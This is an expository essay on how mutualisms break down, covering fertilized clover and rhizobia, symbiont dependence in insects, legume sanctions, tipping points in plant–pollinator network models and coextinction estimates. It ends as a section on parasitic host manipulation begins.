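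A later experiment used whole soil from the same site, after 33 years of fertilizer. Bedwell, Lakis and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, took 48 soil cores, mixed soil from each with liquid and added the mixture to pots of one clover seedling each. They gave the plants no nitrogen. After eight weeks, plants with soil from the fertilized plots had 55% less aboveground biomass.

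Two changes in the soil could account for this. In fertilized soil, the main type of rhizobium in clover nodules was about a third as common, and nodules were far more likely to contain rhizobia with a low-quality version of the genes for the partnership. Bedwell and colleagues attribute roughly half of the lost growth to rarer partners and half to poorer ones. The split is uncertain because they could not tell from their data which effect was larger, and the effect of poorer partners fell just short of statistical significance.

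Since neither experiment gave the test plants a supply of nitrogen, both show what a plant would face if fertilizer stopped after its partners had deteriorated. Suppose that, in the growth equation, a legume with m = 0.1 has 100 partners and B = 0.5, so that it settles at 150. Fertilizer then adds A = 0.15, while over the years the number of partners falls to 33 and B falls to 0.4. The legume is still at 149, so a count of plants would show almost no change. But if the fertilizer stopped, the legume's growth rate when rare would be slightly below zero, and it would slowly die out. In practice, legumes tend to decline in fertilized areas anyway, perhaps because other plants are better at using free nitrogen and crowd them out, so a count might give some warning.

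The evidence that fertilizer makes rhizobia less helpful is mixed. *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?* describes models in which soil nitrogen has almost no effect on how the bacteria evolve, because plants keep withholding resources from nodules that provide little. The models assume that plants can do this consistently even when nitrogen is plentiful and strains differ only moderately, but few studies have reported that they can. The paper also cites a field study by Schmidt, Weese and Lau that found little effect of crop management on the partnership. But crop management changes the soil in several ways at once, which could hide an effect of nitrogen. The Michigan plots isolate nitrogen better, but they represent a single site.

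Nobody yet knows whether the rhizobia would recover if fertilizing stopped. Lau left the question open in LTER's account of the work (LTER is a network of long-term ecological research sites). Bedwell and colleagues think adding the missing rhizobia to the soil might help the clover, but they warn that other bacteria may have taken the rhizobia's place and would keep them out.

### Independence under stress

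Partners may also abandon each other when conditions get worse. Melero-Jiménez, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, grew two strains of *E. coli* that each lacked a gene for making an amino acid. One needed isoleucine, the other methionine, and each supplied what the other lacked. The researchers exposed 48 mixed cultures to salt and another 48 to p-nitrophenol, a toxic pollutant, and diluted the cultures into fresh medium every two days for about 80 generations.

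Numbers fell steeply under both salt and p-nitrophenol, but 37 of the 48 cultures with salt and 41 of the 48 with p-nitrophenol recovered. In every recovered culture, only the strain that had needed isoleucine survived, and it could now grow without being supplied any. Mutations in related genes had apparently given it another way to make isoleucine. The strain that needed methionine had died out, as the growth equation predicts for an obligate partner that loses its supplier.

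The survivors seem to have recovered mainly because they became independent, not because they were especially resistant to salt or p-nitrophenol. The original strain, which can make both amino acids, did not decline towards extinction under either stress. Nor did the dependent strains when each grew alone with the amino acid it needed added to the medium. An outside supply could therefore have prevented the collapse, at least for the length of this experiment. Melero-Jiménez and colleagues say that both strains might survive if both could easily become independent, but this never happened in their cultures. The strain that survived started with an advantage because it outnumbered the other by 2.5 to 1 and so produced more mutants.

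These bacteria had each lost only one gene, so a mutation or so could make them independent. The experiment shows that one partner can escape extinction by abandoning the mutualism. But the recovery rate of about 80% is a poor guide to species with more to replace, such as a fig wasp, which would have to find somewhere else to raise its young.

### How common is breakdown?

Frederickson argued in 2017 that mutualisms break down less often than theory suggests. Much of that theory emphasizes the temptation to cheat. Sørensen and colleagues, for example, consider breakdown always possible because natural selection favours partners that invest less in the relationship.

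Evidence from root fungi supports Frederickson's view. Werner and colleagues place 2,616 of their 3,736 plant species in a group whose partnership with the fungi is highly stable, and estimate that it has lasted in many lineages for more than 350 million years. In their model of plants without a substitute for the fungi, lineages regained the fungi about ten times as readily as they lost them. Werner and colleagues also cite studies showing that bacteria that live with hosts rarely stop being mutualists, and that those that do are more likely to become free-living than parasitic. This suggests that models focused on cheating may overlook the more common way for a mutualism to end, which is for a partner to leave and live independently.

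However, 25 losses in the history of seed plants is a low estimate of breakdown. It leaves out plants that lost only some of their fungi and lineages that lost all of them and soon died out. A partnership that has been stable for millions of years can also deteriorate within decades when conditions change, as the clover experiments show. Frederickson's objection is therefore stronger against the idea that mutualisms are inherently fragile than against concern about a particular partnership in a changing environment.

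### Barriers to finding a new partner

The model assumes that a species can readily use an outside supply, but a substitute partner may be a poor match. If a new partner provides a third of the old one's benefit, B falls from 0.5 to about 0.17 and the partner floor rises from 25 to 150. If it provides only a sixth, B is below m and no number of partners is enough.

Nematodes of the genus *Steinernema*, tiny worms that infect insects, carry *Xenorhabdus* bacteria that help them kill and digest the insect. Each nematode species normally carries one species of bacteria. Dinges, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Post‐association barrier to host switching maintained despite strong selection*, gave one nematode a strain of bacteria from another nematode species that lived on the same hillside. The new pair produced young in 21% of the caterpillars it infected, compared with 66% for the nematode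 with its usual bacteria. Its successful infections produced about half as many young, and these carried about a tenth as many bacteria.

Dinges and colleagues then tried to improve the match by selection. They used the most productive infections to infect the next group of caterpillars and repeated this over nine rounds, but the new pair did not improve. They followed only one lineage, so another might have had a useful mutation, and in nature bacteria can also acquire genes from related strains. Still, the pair had seemed the most promising candidate because it was the only one of ten mismatched combinations in an earlier experiment that infected insects.

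Some species are less particular about their partners. In *Fitness costs of symbiont switching using entomopathogenic nematodes as a model*, McMullen, Peterson and colleagues (2017) tested three nematode species with bacteria from other nematodes. Mismatched pairs generally had fewer young and were less deadly to insects. *Steinernema intermedium* did badly with every unfamiliar strain, but *Steinernema puntauvense* did fairly well with many of them. The same bacteria could therefore be a workable substitute for one nematode and almost useless to another, so having alternative partners nearby does not show how much a species depends on its present one.

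## Does being needed protect a species?

The nematodes and their bacteria suit each other because they evolved together. A species can also evolve a new dependence on another. It may lose the ability to do something that its neighbours do anyway, or adapt so thoroughly to an infection that it can no longer live without it. The species it depends on need not benefit in either case.

### Losing what others supply

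*Prochlorococcus*, a tiny photosynthetic bacterium, is among the most abundant organisms in the open ocean, yet small amounts of hydrogen peroxide kill it. A few hours of sunlight on sterile seawater produces enough peroxide to kill a pure culture. Most related bacteria of the genus *Synechococcus* have a gene for an enzyme that destroys peroxide, and the common ancestor probably had it too. *Prochlorococcus* now relies on other microbes to remove peroxide. Peroxide crosses cell membranes about as easily as water does, so a cell that removes it from its interior also lowers the concentration outside.

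Morris, Lenski and Zinser (2012), in *The Black Queen Hypothesis*, argue that natural selection favours losing a costly function if enough of its benefit leaks out of other cells. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid the queen of spades but somebody has to hold it. The enzyme contains iron, which is scarce in much of the ocean, and a cell without it needs about 0.2% less. If growth speeds up in proportion, mutants without the gene gain on their ancestors by about 0.14% a day. Morris and colleagues calculate that the descendants of one mutant could make up 99% of a world population of 10²⁵ cells in under 125 years. (This assumes a perfectly mixed ocean and ignores chance, which eliminates most new mutants, even useful ones, within a few generations.)

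The saving has to exceed the cost of doing without the function. Let k be the rate of peroxide removal that a mutant gets from its neighbours, and kmax the rate it needs to grow at full speed. In the simplest version of the model, for a mutant that can't survive alone:

cost of losing the gene = (kmax − k)/kmax

With a saving of 0.002, losing the gene is an advantage only if neighbours provide more than 99.8% of kmax. So even a tiny saving can make a species depend on its neighbours for survival, but gene loss stops once the supply falls slightly below kmax, and the function becomes rare without disappearing. Morris and colleagues think this may explain why nitrogen-fixing species, which convert nitrogen gas as rhizobia do, make up less than 1% of the ocean's cyanobacteria.

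Other functions may leak too little for this to happen. *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* combined a model with images of single *E. coli* cells, some of which had lost the ability to make an amino acid. The mutants grew poorly because their neighbours leaked little of the amino acid and clusters of mutants used it up. They had an advantage only if the researchers added amino acids or leakage exceeded a threshold.

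Morris and colleagues suggest that the microbes providing such functions have "job security", because the whole community depends on them. Their model supports this only in part. If a mutant's ancestors are the only source of protection, the mutant can't eliminate them, because its advantage disappears as they become scarce. But if unrelated species remove enough peroxide, the mutant drives its ancestors extinct. Selection then preserves peroxide removal, but not any particular species that does it. Several species do seem to protect *Prochlorococcus*, including its competitors, according to *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*. *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* describes the protectors as passive helpers, which affect other species inadvertently. Some of them may still benefit, since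 they feed on organic carbon that *Prochlorococcus* produces.

### Adapting to an infection

In 1972 the biologist Kwang Jeon reported on a culture of amoebae that had accidentally become infected with bacteria. According to Sørensen and colleagues, the infection killed some amoebae and left the others smaller, slower to grow and more sensitive to starvation. Jeon kept the culture going for five years, or hundreds of amoeba generations, without selecting for any particular result. By the end, the amoebae grew normally but still carried as many bacteria as before.

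Jeon exchanged nuclei between the evolved amoebae and the ancestral strain to find out whether the hosts had changed too, or whether the bacteria had simply become less harmful. The evolved nucleus could no longer survive without the bacteria.

In *Resuscitation of amebae deprived of essential symbiotes*, Lorch and Jeon (1980) removed the bacteria by another method, growing the amoebae at 26.5 °C, and the amoebae lost their viability. Injecting isolated bacteria could at first revive them, so the missing bacteria were at least part of the cause, though the heat may also have contributed. After a long time without bacteria, the changes in the amoebae became irreversible.

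There is no sign that the evolved amoebae did better than their ancestors did before the infection. Suppose the ancestors grew at 0.1 per head, and the evolved amoebae grow at 0.1 with the bacteria and −0.1 without them. Removing the bacteria lowers the growth rate by 0.2, which makes them look beneficial, but the lineage grows no faster than it did before the infection. In *Wolbachia, bottled water, and the dark side of symbiosis*, Sullivan (2017) calls such relationships addictive because the microbe creates a need that did not exist before.

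Jeon's experiment followed a single infection, so it can't show how often infections end in dependence. But parasites have probably become useful many times. Sørensen and colleagues cite a reconstruction of the ancestry of 42 beneficial bacterial symbionts, of which 32 probably began as parasites and 9 as mutualists. The origin of the other one is unclear.

### Why dependence is hard to reverse

Aphids feed on plant sap, which contains too little of several essential amino acids. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in their cells, has supplied the rest for about 150 million years. Bennett and Moran (2015), in *Heritable symbiosis*, compare this kind of partnership to a rabbit hole, which is easier to enter than to leave.

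One reason is that the host comes to need its partner for more than the original service. An aphid without *Buchnera* has few or no offspring even if its diet contains enough nutrients, because aphids have evolved with the bacteria for so long that their development now depends on them. Replacing the amino acids that the bacteria provide would therefore cover only part of the shortfall. In the growth equation, m has increased since the partnership began, so an outside supply that would once have freed the aphid from needing the bacteria is no longer enough.

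The bacteria also deteriorate. They pass only from mother to offspring, in small numbers and without exchanging genes, so harmful mutations easily become permanent by chance. Hosts that compensate for the damage survive, and their compensation makes the next loss less harmful to the bacteria. In mealybugs, for example, the bacteria have lost most of their genes for building a cell envelope, and the insect has genes that perform this function. Some insect symbionts have fewer than 150 genes left and could not live alone.

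If the host's food is rich in a nutrient for long enough, the bacteria may lose the genes for making it, and the host then needs that food permanently. Bennett and Moran report that *Buchnera* has lost such genes in some aphids that live in galls, where the sap is probably richer.

Biologists know of few hosts that have escaped dependence on their symbionts. One group of leafhoppers may have lost its symbionts after switching from sap to other plant tissue. Genome decay in symbionts is not inevitable, however. Earthworm symbionts pass to offspring from both parents and still take up foreign DNA, and their genomes have not shrunk.

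### Shared reproduction

In the growth equation, being needed protects a species only if the species that depends on it also helps it grow. This happens automatically when a symbiont passes from a host to its offspring, because the symbiont then multiplies only if its host does.

The interests of host and symbiont still aren't identical. Sørensen and colleagues explain that they would be only if the two always dispersed together and reproduced in step. A mutant symbiont that divides faster than the others can increase its share within each host, even if the host has fewer young as a result. Host families in which it takes over then lose out to other families, which limits its spread but doesn't prevent new mutants from arising. Aphids and grain weevils seem to contain their symbionts with small proteins like those insects use against infections.

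Inheritance does not guarantee a symbiont its place either. Bennett and Moran describe many hosts that have added a new symbiont to a deteriorating one or replaced the old one. The aphid *Cinara cedri* has a second bacterium that makes several amino acids its *Buchnera* no longer makes. In one group of spittlebugs, a newcomer has completely replaced a partner called *Zinderia*, apparently after first living beside it in different cells. Weevils acquired their original symbiont about 125 million years ago, and several lineages have since exchanged it for another. Replacements are rare on the timescale on which new insect species form, so symbionts have some security, but these insects have kept a source of nutrients rather than a particular symbiont. The new symbionts then begin to deteriorate as the old ones did.

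### Choosing and punishing partners

Many hosts don't inherit their partners. Each young legume, for example, has to acquire its rhizobia from the soil. It admits bacteria that produce the right chemical signal, but it can't reliably exclude those that will fix little nitrogen. Bobtail squid are more selective and screen their luminous bacteria in several stages.

Rhizobia fix nitrogen for plants, but the reason is not obvious. One plant usually houses several strains, which all benefit if the plant grows, but only those that fix nitrogen spend energy to help it grow. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) used models to argue against two possible explanations: that fixing nitrogen helps related bacteria in the nearby soil, and that it benefits the bacteria that do it by enlarging the plant. The alternative explanation is that plants withhold resources from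 nodules that provide little nitrogen.

*Passwords and eviction notices* (2011) recounts how Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested this idea on soybeans in 2003. They forced normally helpful rhizobia to stop helping by replacing the air around the nodules with argon and oxygen, leaving only traces of nitrogen. By their estimate, this cut nitrogen fixation to about 1% of normal. They compared treated and untreated bacteria at three scales:

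- whole plants, in 11 pairs, for about three months
- two halves of the same root system, in 12 plants, for five weeks
- single nodules on the same plant, in six repeats of the experiment, for ten days.

At each scale, bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had roughly half the reproductive success of those that could. The second and third comparisons matter most, because a plant with no working nodules might have had less to give. When some nodules on a plant worked and others did not, the working ones grew heavier. Oxygen inside the single non-fixing nodules fell within two days, and the plant controls how much oxygen enters, so restricting it is a likely means of punishment. Lack of nitrogen itself is unlikely to have held the bacteria back, because Kiers and colleagues calculated that the remaining 1% would have been enough for the bacteria to quadruple in ten days, though they did not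 test this directly.

Rhizobia that fix little nitrogen are still not very rare, though they should be if sanctions work this well. Each nodule in the experiment contained a single strain, but *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a later conference abstract, reports that nodules with several strains are common in wild annual lupines. It also reports that soybeans impose only partial sanctions on nodules with intermediate rates of fixation.

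Suppose two bacteria start each nodule. Two fixers leave 200 descendants, two non-fixers leave 100, and a mixed pair leaves 150. If the non-fixer produces 60% of the mixed pair's descendants, it leaves 90 and the fixer leaves 60. With random pairing, non-fixers still decline, because fixers paired with each other leave 100 descendants each. But if non-fixers produce more than two thirds of the descendants in mixed nodules, they spread despite the sanctions.

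Researchers also disagree about how common sanctions are beyond legumes. Sørensen and colleagues write that many natural systems support the theory that hosts police their partners, citing partner choice and screening among the examples. Bennett and Moran find no known case of such policing in insect symbioses, although aphids might selectively destroy the cells that house unproductive bacteria. A response that looks like punishment may not have evolved as one. Frederickson suggested in 2013 that hosts could have had such responses before the partnership began. The soybean experiment is strong evidence that a plant responds when a nodule almost stops working, but weaker evidence about what happens in ordinary soils, where the differences between strains may be much smaller.

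Choice and sanctions favor good suppliers over bad ones. Because they reward the nitrogen supplied, they also leave a good supplier vulnerable if a better one arrives.

### Keeping the service and controlling the supplier

A species that needs another benefits from preserving the service it gets. Whether doing so also preserves the supplier's numbers, freedom or welfare depends on how the supplier produces the service.

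An obligate species with m = 0.1, B = 0.5 and h = 100 grows fastest with about 216 partners if maintaining each one lowers its growth rate by 0.0005. That is many more than it needs to survive, but any more would slow its growth. If each partner became more productive, so that h fell to 50, the best number would fall to about 174.

*Paramecium bursaria* appears to manage the algae inside it in this way. Sørensen and colleagues report that each host cell keeps the most algae in dim light and fewer in bright light, when each alga can produce more sugar. In the dark, when the algae produce no sugar, the host also keeps fewer and eventually digests or expels them. In a model of the exchange, this pattern minimizes the nitrogen the host uses for each unit of carbon it gets. The algae seem to be short of nitrogen, and they give up an estimated 57% of the carbon they fix, compared with about 95%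 for coral algae.

Although *Paramecium*'s algae grow faster outside their host, they may meet hosts there that try to capture them. In a 1998 model by Law and Dieckmann, a captured species can reproduce faster inside its host than outside, where it must use resources for defence. By that comparison it is a mutualist, though it would do best if the host didn't exist. Leaving may also become harder over time. In a five-year laboratory culture of algae, bacteria and single-celled predators, some algae evolved to live inside the predators and others to live freely, and the free-living algae outcompeted any that escaped from the predators.

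A partner that several species need can receive less from each. Johnson and colleagues modeled the hawkmoth and the two *Datura* species it pollinates. In their model, each plant evolves to attract the moth less and defend itself more if the other plant is also present. With these traits, either plant alone would drive the moth extinct. Presumably each plant can survive with them because the other helps sustain the moth.

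Slave-making ants need their hosts as much as an aphid needs *Buchnera*. Workers of the genus *Polyergus* can't feed themselves or raise their own young. They raid the nests of other ants and carry off pupae, which emerge in the raiders' nest and do both jobs. The raided colony loses part of its workforce. If raiders destroy too many nests, they eventually run out of captured workers, so the host can decline only so far before the raiders do too. The raiders' dependence gives the raided colonies no other protection.

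Livestock can be very numerous and still fare badly. There are more than a billion cattle, while the aurochs, their wild ancestor, died out in the seventeenth century. People protect cattle from predators and hunger, but also decide when they breed, where they live and when they die. Needing milk gives a farmer a reason to treat an infection that reduces the yield, but much less reason to prevent suffering that does not affect the yield, or to keep an old cow that a younger one can replace.

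## How do losses spread through a network of dependent species?

In the models so far, each species has had one partner. Most plants and pollinators have several, and losing one may do little harm if the others provide the same service. If half of all pollinator species vanish at random, a plant that relies on one species has a 50% chance of losing it. A plant with two has a 25% chance of losing both, and a plant with four has about a 6% chance of losing all four.

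Having several pollinator species protects a plant less as losses mount. If 90% of pollinator species vanish at random, a plant with four has a 66% chance of losing them all. Random losses therefore eliminate few plants at first and many towards the end.

### Removing pollinators one species at a time

Networks of plants and pollinators tend to be nested, which means that specialists interact with a subset of the partners that generalists have. A small nested network looks like this:

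| Pollinator | Plant 1 | Plant 2 | Plant 3 | Plant 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | visits | visits | visits | visits |
| B | visits | visits | visits | – |
| C | visits | visits | – | – |
| D | visits | – | – | – |

The most specialized plant, plant 4, relies on the most generalist pollinator, A. If the pollinators vanish in order from A to D, one plant loses its last visitor at each step. If they vanish from D to A, all four plants lose their last visitor at the same time, when A goes.

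Memmott, Waser and Price (2004), in *Tolerance of pollination networks to species extinctions*, simulated species losses in two large networks, using records of flower visits published in the 1920s. The network from Pikes Peak, Colorado, had 97 plant species and 275 pollinator species, and the one from the area around Carlinville, Illinois, had 456 and 1,428. Memmott and colleagues removed the pollinators in three different sequences and counted a plant as extinct once it had no visitors left.

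| Order of removal | Reason for testing it | Effect on plants |
|---|---|---|
| random | baseline | most losses came after 70–80% of pollinators had gone |
| fewest links first | specialists are often rare and at greatest risk | very few losses until almost all pollinators had gone, then a sudden drop |
| most links first | worst case, such as a decline of honeybees and bumblebees | roughly steady losses |

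When specialist pollinators were removed first from the Illinois network, the plants were almost unaffected until only the ten most generalist pollinators remained. Even the worst case caused no sudden collapse. Only 18% of the Colorado plants and 11% of the Illinois plants had just one visitor species, and because the networks were nested, each removal left only a few plants without visitors.

Two pollination networks were much more fragile when Memmott and colleagues removed plants as well as pollinators, starting with the species that had the most links. Both networks collapsed after losing just over a fifth of all species, because removing a generalist plant or pollinator also eliminated specialists that depended on it. Memmott and colleagues thought this less realistic than removing only pollinators, which seem to be at greater risk than plants, but they also found that the networks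 tolerated fewer extinctions as the risk to plants rose.

In these simulations, a plant is treated as safe as long as one pollinator species still visits it. Memmott and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the damage. The obligate species in the earlier examples needed at least 25 partners to avoid decline. If four pollinator species supply ten partners each, losing one still leaves 30, but losing two leaves only 20. If half of all pollinator species vanish at random, the chance of losing at least two of the four is 69%, while the chance of losing all four is 6%.

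### Predicted and recorded coextinctions

Coextinction is the loss of one species as a result of the loss of another that it depends on. In 2004 Koh, Dunn and colleagues, in *Species Coextinctions and the Biodiversity Crisis*, estimated how common it might be. They used records of which hosts each dependent species uses, for groups that included fig wasps, lice, mites and butterflies, and calculated how many species would lose all their hosts if hosts died out in random order. They then fitted a formula for groups with less complete records:

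share of dependents lost = E − E·(0.43 − 0.35·E)·ln(s)

Here E is the share of hosts lost and s is the average number of hosts per dependent species. If half the hosts disappear and the average is four, the formula predicts the loss of 32% of dependent species, compared with 6% if every species had exactly four hosts. The prediction is higher because a group with an average of four hosts can include many specialists. If three quarters of a group have one host each and the rest have 13, the average is four, but losing half the hosts eliminates more than a third of the group.

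Koh and colleagues estimated that at least 200 species had already died out with their hosts, and that another 6,300 would follow if all the hosts then listed as threatened died out. Some hosts support many dependents. The army ant *Eciton burchelli* has at least 100, including beetles, mites and birds.

Biologists have documented only a small fraction of the predicted coextinctions. *The sixth mass coextinction* (Dunn, Harris and colleagues, 2009) calls this a paradox, since models suggest that coextinction may be the most common form of biodiversity loss. Koh and colleagues suggest that few coextinctions have occurred so far partly because the first host losses affect mainly specialists. But their estimate of 200 coextinctions already accounts for this, so the gap between that estimate and the number documented needs another explanation.

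Some coextinctions may be undocumented because nobody has looked for them. In Live Science's *Domino Effect of 'Co-extinction' Pinned Down*, Heather Proctor, one of Koh's co-authors, explains that for most extinct hosts, researchers have either not examined the museum specimens or have none to examine. Host records may also be incomplete, which would make dependents seem more specialized than they are. A louse of the extinct passenger pigeon was the best-known example of coextinction until biologists found it alive on other birds.

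A dependent species can also die out while its host survives. According to Live Science, the California condor's louse disappeared because conservationists rid the birds of parasites while saving the condor from extinction. The formula leaves out such losses, as well as hosts that nobody has recorded. The best evidence that Koh and colleagues cite for a link between losses comes from local losses in Singapore, where butterfly species tended to disappear where their caterpillars' food plants had.

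### Collapse when populations respond to one another

A list of links shows who depends on whom, but not how numerous each species is. Lever and colleagues (2014) gave every species in a simulated network its own growth equation. For a pollinator, leaving out a trickle of immigrants that lets lost species return, it is:

growth per head = r − d + G/(1 + T·G) − s·N − competition from other pollinators

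The r and s·N terms are the same as before, and r was positive for every species at the start. The other terms are:

- d, the damage from a worsening condition such as pesticide use, which lowered the growth of every pollinator equally.
- G, the help from plants, found by multiplying the number of each plant the pollinator visits by the strength of the link and adding the results. Handling time, T, limits this benefit to 1/T.
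- competition from other pollinators, which Lever and colleagues made much weaker than crowding within a species.

The equation for plants is the same but without d. Most simulations had 25 plants and 25 pollinators. Lever and colleagues raised d in small steps, letting the populations settle after each one, until every pollinator had died out, and then lowered d again.

In networks with few links arranged at random, pollinators usually disappeared in several separate collapses. In more nested networks with the same number of links, they usually survived longer and then all collapsed together. Adding links had the same effect as increasing nestedness.

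An example with two plants and two pollinators, and no competition between species, shows why. All four species have B = 0.5, h = 100 and s = 0.001. The plants have r = 0.01, so each settles at 10 if it has no pollinators. Before subtracting d, the stronger pollinator has r = 0.1 and the weaker one has r = 0.05. In one network, each pollinator visits its own plant. In the other, both pollinators visit both plants, but each link is 0.71 times as strong, following Lever and colleagues' rule for species with two partners.

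| Network | Weaker pollinator collapses at | Stronger pollinator collapses at | First pollinator can return below |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate plants | d = 0.322 | d = 0.372 | d = 0.145 |
| shared plants | d = 0.402 | d = 0.402 | d = 0.162 |

When the pollinators share plants, each increases the other's food supply, so both survive conditions that would eliminate either one alone. Just before the collapse, there are about 76 of the stronger pollinator and 26 of the weaker. The stronger one could survive alone with the two plants only if d were below 0.387, so once the weaker one can no longer survive, both die out. The plants then drop from about 220 each to 10.

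Returning d to 0.40 does not bring the pollinators back, because a few newcomers would find only 10 of each plant. The two-species fold shows the same hysteresis. The gap between collapse and recovery is slightly wider with shared plants (0.240 compared with 0.227). Lever and colleagues also found that the gap widened as networks became more nested or gained links.

One study slightly raised each pollinator's growth rate to measure its effect on the others. Pollinators that shared a plant had an increasingly positive effect on one another as conditions worsened, even though they competed directly. Those that did not share a plant had an increasingly negative effect on one another and collapsed independently.

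These results can be reconciled with those of Memmott and colleagues, who found that nestedness made networks more tolerant of species loss. Memmott and colleagues removed one species at a time and left the others untouched, while Lever and colleagues harmed all pollinators at once. Having many pollinators protects a plant if a disease kills one of them, but it offers less protection against a pesticide that weakens them all.

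Lever and colleagues also kept only networks in which every species could survive at the start. They redrew the growth rates and other values up to 500 times to find ones that allowed this. This is a reasonable way to study a collapse, but their percentages describe selected model communities and can't be read as risks for real ones.

### Reducing a network to two equations

With 50 species, the model has 50 equations, which makes it hard to see what determines the tipping point. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting tipping points in mutualistic networks through dimension reduction*, replaced all the plants with one average plant and all the pollinators with one average pollinator. If P is the number of plants and g the average strength of their help, then, apart from immigration:

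growth per head of pollinators = r − d + g·P/(1 + T·g·P) − s·(number of pollinators)

The plants have a matching equation without d. This is the growth equation from the first section, with B = 1/T and h = 1/(T·g), so a large network can behave much like a single pair.

The result depends on the type of average. In the small nested network above, the four pollinators visit 4, 3, 2 and 1 plants, so the ordinary average is 2.5. Weighting each pollinator by its number of links gives (16 + 9 + 4 + 1)/10, or 3. The weighted average gives more influence to generalists, which provide more of the pollination. Jiang and colleagues found that they needed weighted averages because links in real networks are not random enough for a simple average to work.

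They tested the method on 59 networks with links recorded in the field. In one set of simulations they removed a growing share of the pollinators, and in another they raised the pollinators' death rate. In a commentary on the work, *Predicting tipping points in complex environmental systems*, Moore (2018) reports that the two equations accurately predicted the tipping point in every case that had one, although the accuracy depended on the averaging method. The equations also correctly showed no tipping point where the full model had none. Raising the death rate produced hysteresis, while removing pollinators from networks with low intrinsic growth rates produced a tipping point without it.

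This is a good result for such a drastic simplification. However, the populations in the full networks were also simulated, so the test shows only that a small model can reproduce a large one, not that either can predict when real pollinator populations will collapse.

The example with two plants and two pollinators shows that averaging should work when the pollinators share the plants, but not when the plants are separate. Suppose a single pollinator replaces the two, with an r of 0.075, halfway between theirs. When the plants are shared, this average pollinator collapses at d = 0.402, as the real pair does. When the plants are separate, it collapses at about 0.347, after the weaker pollinator has died out but while the stronger one survives. *Extinction Chains Reveal Intermediate Phases Between the Safety and Collapse* makes the same criticism of existing methods, which usually assume that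 all species face a similar threat and survive or die out together.

Averaging can also miss partial collapses. *Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks* describes a state between full survival and collapse in a network with many species. The averaged, two-equation version did not produce that state at any of the values the researchers tried.

Laurence, Doyon and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral dimension reduction of complex dynamical networks*, objected that nobody had explained why a species' number of links should determine its weight. They derived weights from the whole pattern of links, so that a species counts for more if its partners are well connected. Their method worked better in densely linked networks than in sparse ones, and the number of species had little effect on how well it worked. *Dimension reduction of dynamics on modular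 and heterogeneous directed networks* (2022) tested weights of this kind on a real plant–pollinator network. Even a single equation with these weights located the tipping point well, while simple averages needed more groups of species.

A network's survival can also depend on how fast conditions change. In *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023), simulated networks collapsed because conditions changed too fast, even though the populations could have adjusted to the same change if it had been slower. Keeping d below its critical value therefore does not guarantee that a network will survive, even if that value is accurate.

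### Warning signs

If a network behaves like a single pair near its tipping point, it should recover more slowly from small disturbances as that point approaches. *Critical slowing down as early warning for the onset of collapse* tested this by simulating gradual deterioration in 79 networks whose links came from field data. An abrupt first extinction led to a series of further losses and eventually to complete collapse. Populations did recover more slowly from disturbances before the first extinction, and specialists appeared to be the most useful species to monitor.

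Moore notes that some models, especially those with several stable states or chaotic dynamics, shift abruptly without any warning. *Network resilience* (2020), a review, finds no universal early-warning signal. Detecting a slower recovery also requires frequent counts over a long period, and random weather can obscure the trend. Newer methods track how species influence one another as well as their numbers, but the ecological example in *Utilizing Causal Network Markers to Identify Tipping Points ahead of Critical Transition* is also a simulated mutualistic network.

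### Species that switch partners

The models above keep the links fixed, but a bee that can't find its usual flowers may visit others. In the small nested network, losing pollinator A leaves plant 4 without a visitor, but if B starts visiting it, no plant is lost. Memmott and colleagues recognized that their simulations left out this kind of switching. In their 2023 review, *The Resilience of Plant–Pollinator Networks*, Bascompte and Scheffer name this "rewiring" as one of the main ways pollinator communities might become more resilient.

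Pollinators can also change how much time they spend on plants they already visit. Fernanda Valdovinos and colleagues modelled generalists that shift their effort to plants where other visitors have left more nectar. These are often specialist plants, which then get more pollination. Specialist pollinators, in turn, have less competition for the nectar of popular plants. With this behaviour, nestedness no longer made the simulated networks less stable. Lever and colleagues assume that a pollinator's links and their strengths stay the same as plants become scarce.

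Pollinators can't always switch to another plant. A short-tongued bee can't reach the nectar in a deep flower, and an insect that flies only in spring can't pollinate a plant that blooms in autumn. Generalists may also stop visiting a plant once it becomes too rare to be worth the trip, which would speed its decline. If switching leads more pollinators to share the same plants, the network might last longer but then collapse all at once, as in the simulations with more links. Whether switching reduces the losses or only delays them therefore depends on how quickly pollinators can switch and how many of the remaining plants they can use.

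Field records of which pollinators visit which plants can't show whether a whole community has a tipping point, because they don't measure how much each visit adds to population growth. Many of these network models use observed links, but their growth rates, benefits and responses to stress are mostly assumed. The yeast and bacteria experiments described earlier support thresholds in populations of one or two kinds of cell, which are far simpler than a meadow with hundreds of species. Bascompte and Scheffer consider the gap between theoretical advice and practical use the most pressing problem in the field. To test for a community-wide tipping point, researchers would have to worsen conditions gradually in several replicate communities, count both plants and pollinators throughout, and then improve conditions again to see whether recovery begins at the same level as collapse did.

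## How do parasites make hosts work for them?

Some parasites change an animal's behaviour from inside its body. A killifish with flukes in its brain case darts to the surface, where herons hunt, and the flukes can breed only inside a bird. Biologists call this host manipulation. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* (Hafer, 2016) defines it as a change in host behaviour that a parasite induces and that increases the parasite's fitness. It is an example of what Richard Dawkins called an extended phenotype, an effect of an organism's genes outside its own body.

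Sick animals often behave oddly, so odd behaviour alone does not show that a parasite is manipulating its host. The change has to raise the parasite's chance of reaching its next host, and it must be more than a by-product of illness. Where the next host is a predator, researchers can test the first condition by counting how many infected and uninfected animals it eats. The second condition is harder to test, but it helps if the change is too specific or too well timed to be general sickness. Researchers also have to show that the infection came before the behaviour, because a reckless animal may pick up more parasites.

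### Flukes that make fish conspicuous

The fluke *Euhaplorchis californiensis* lives in the salt marshes of southern California. Adults breed in birds, and horn snails eat the eggs in bird droppings. Larvae then leave the snails and form cysts on the brains of killifish, often more than a thousand per fish.

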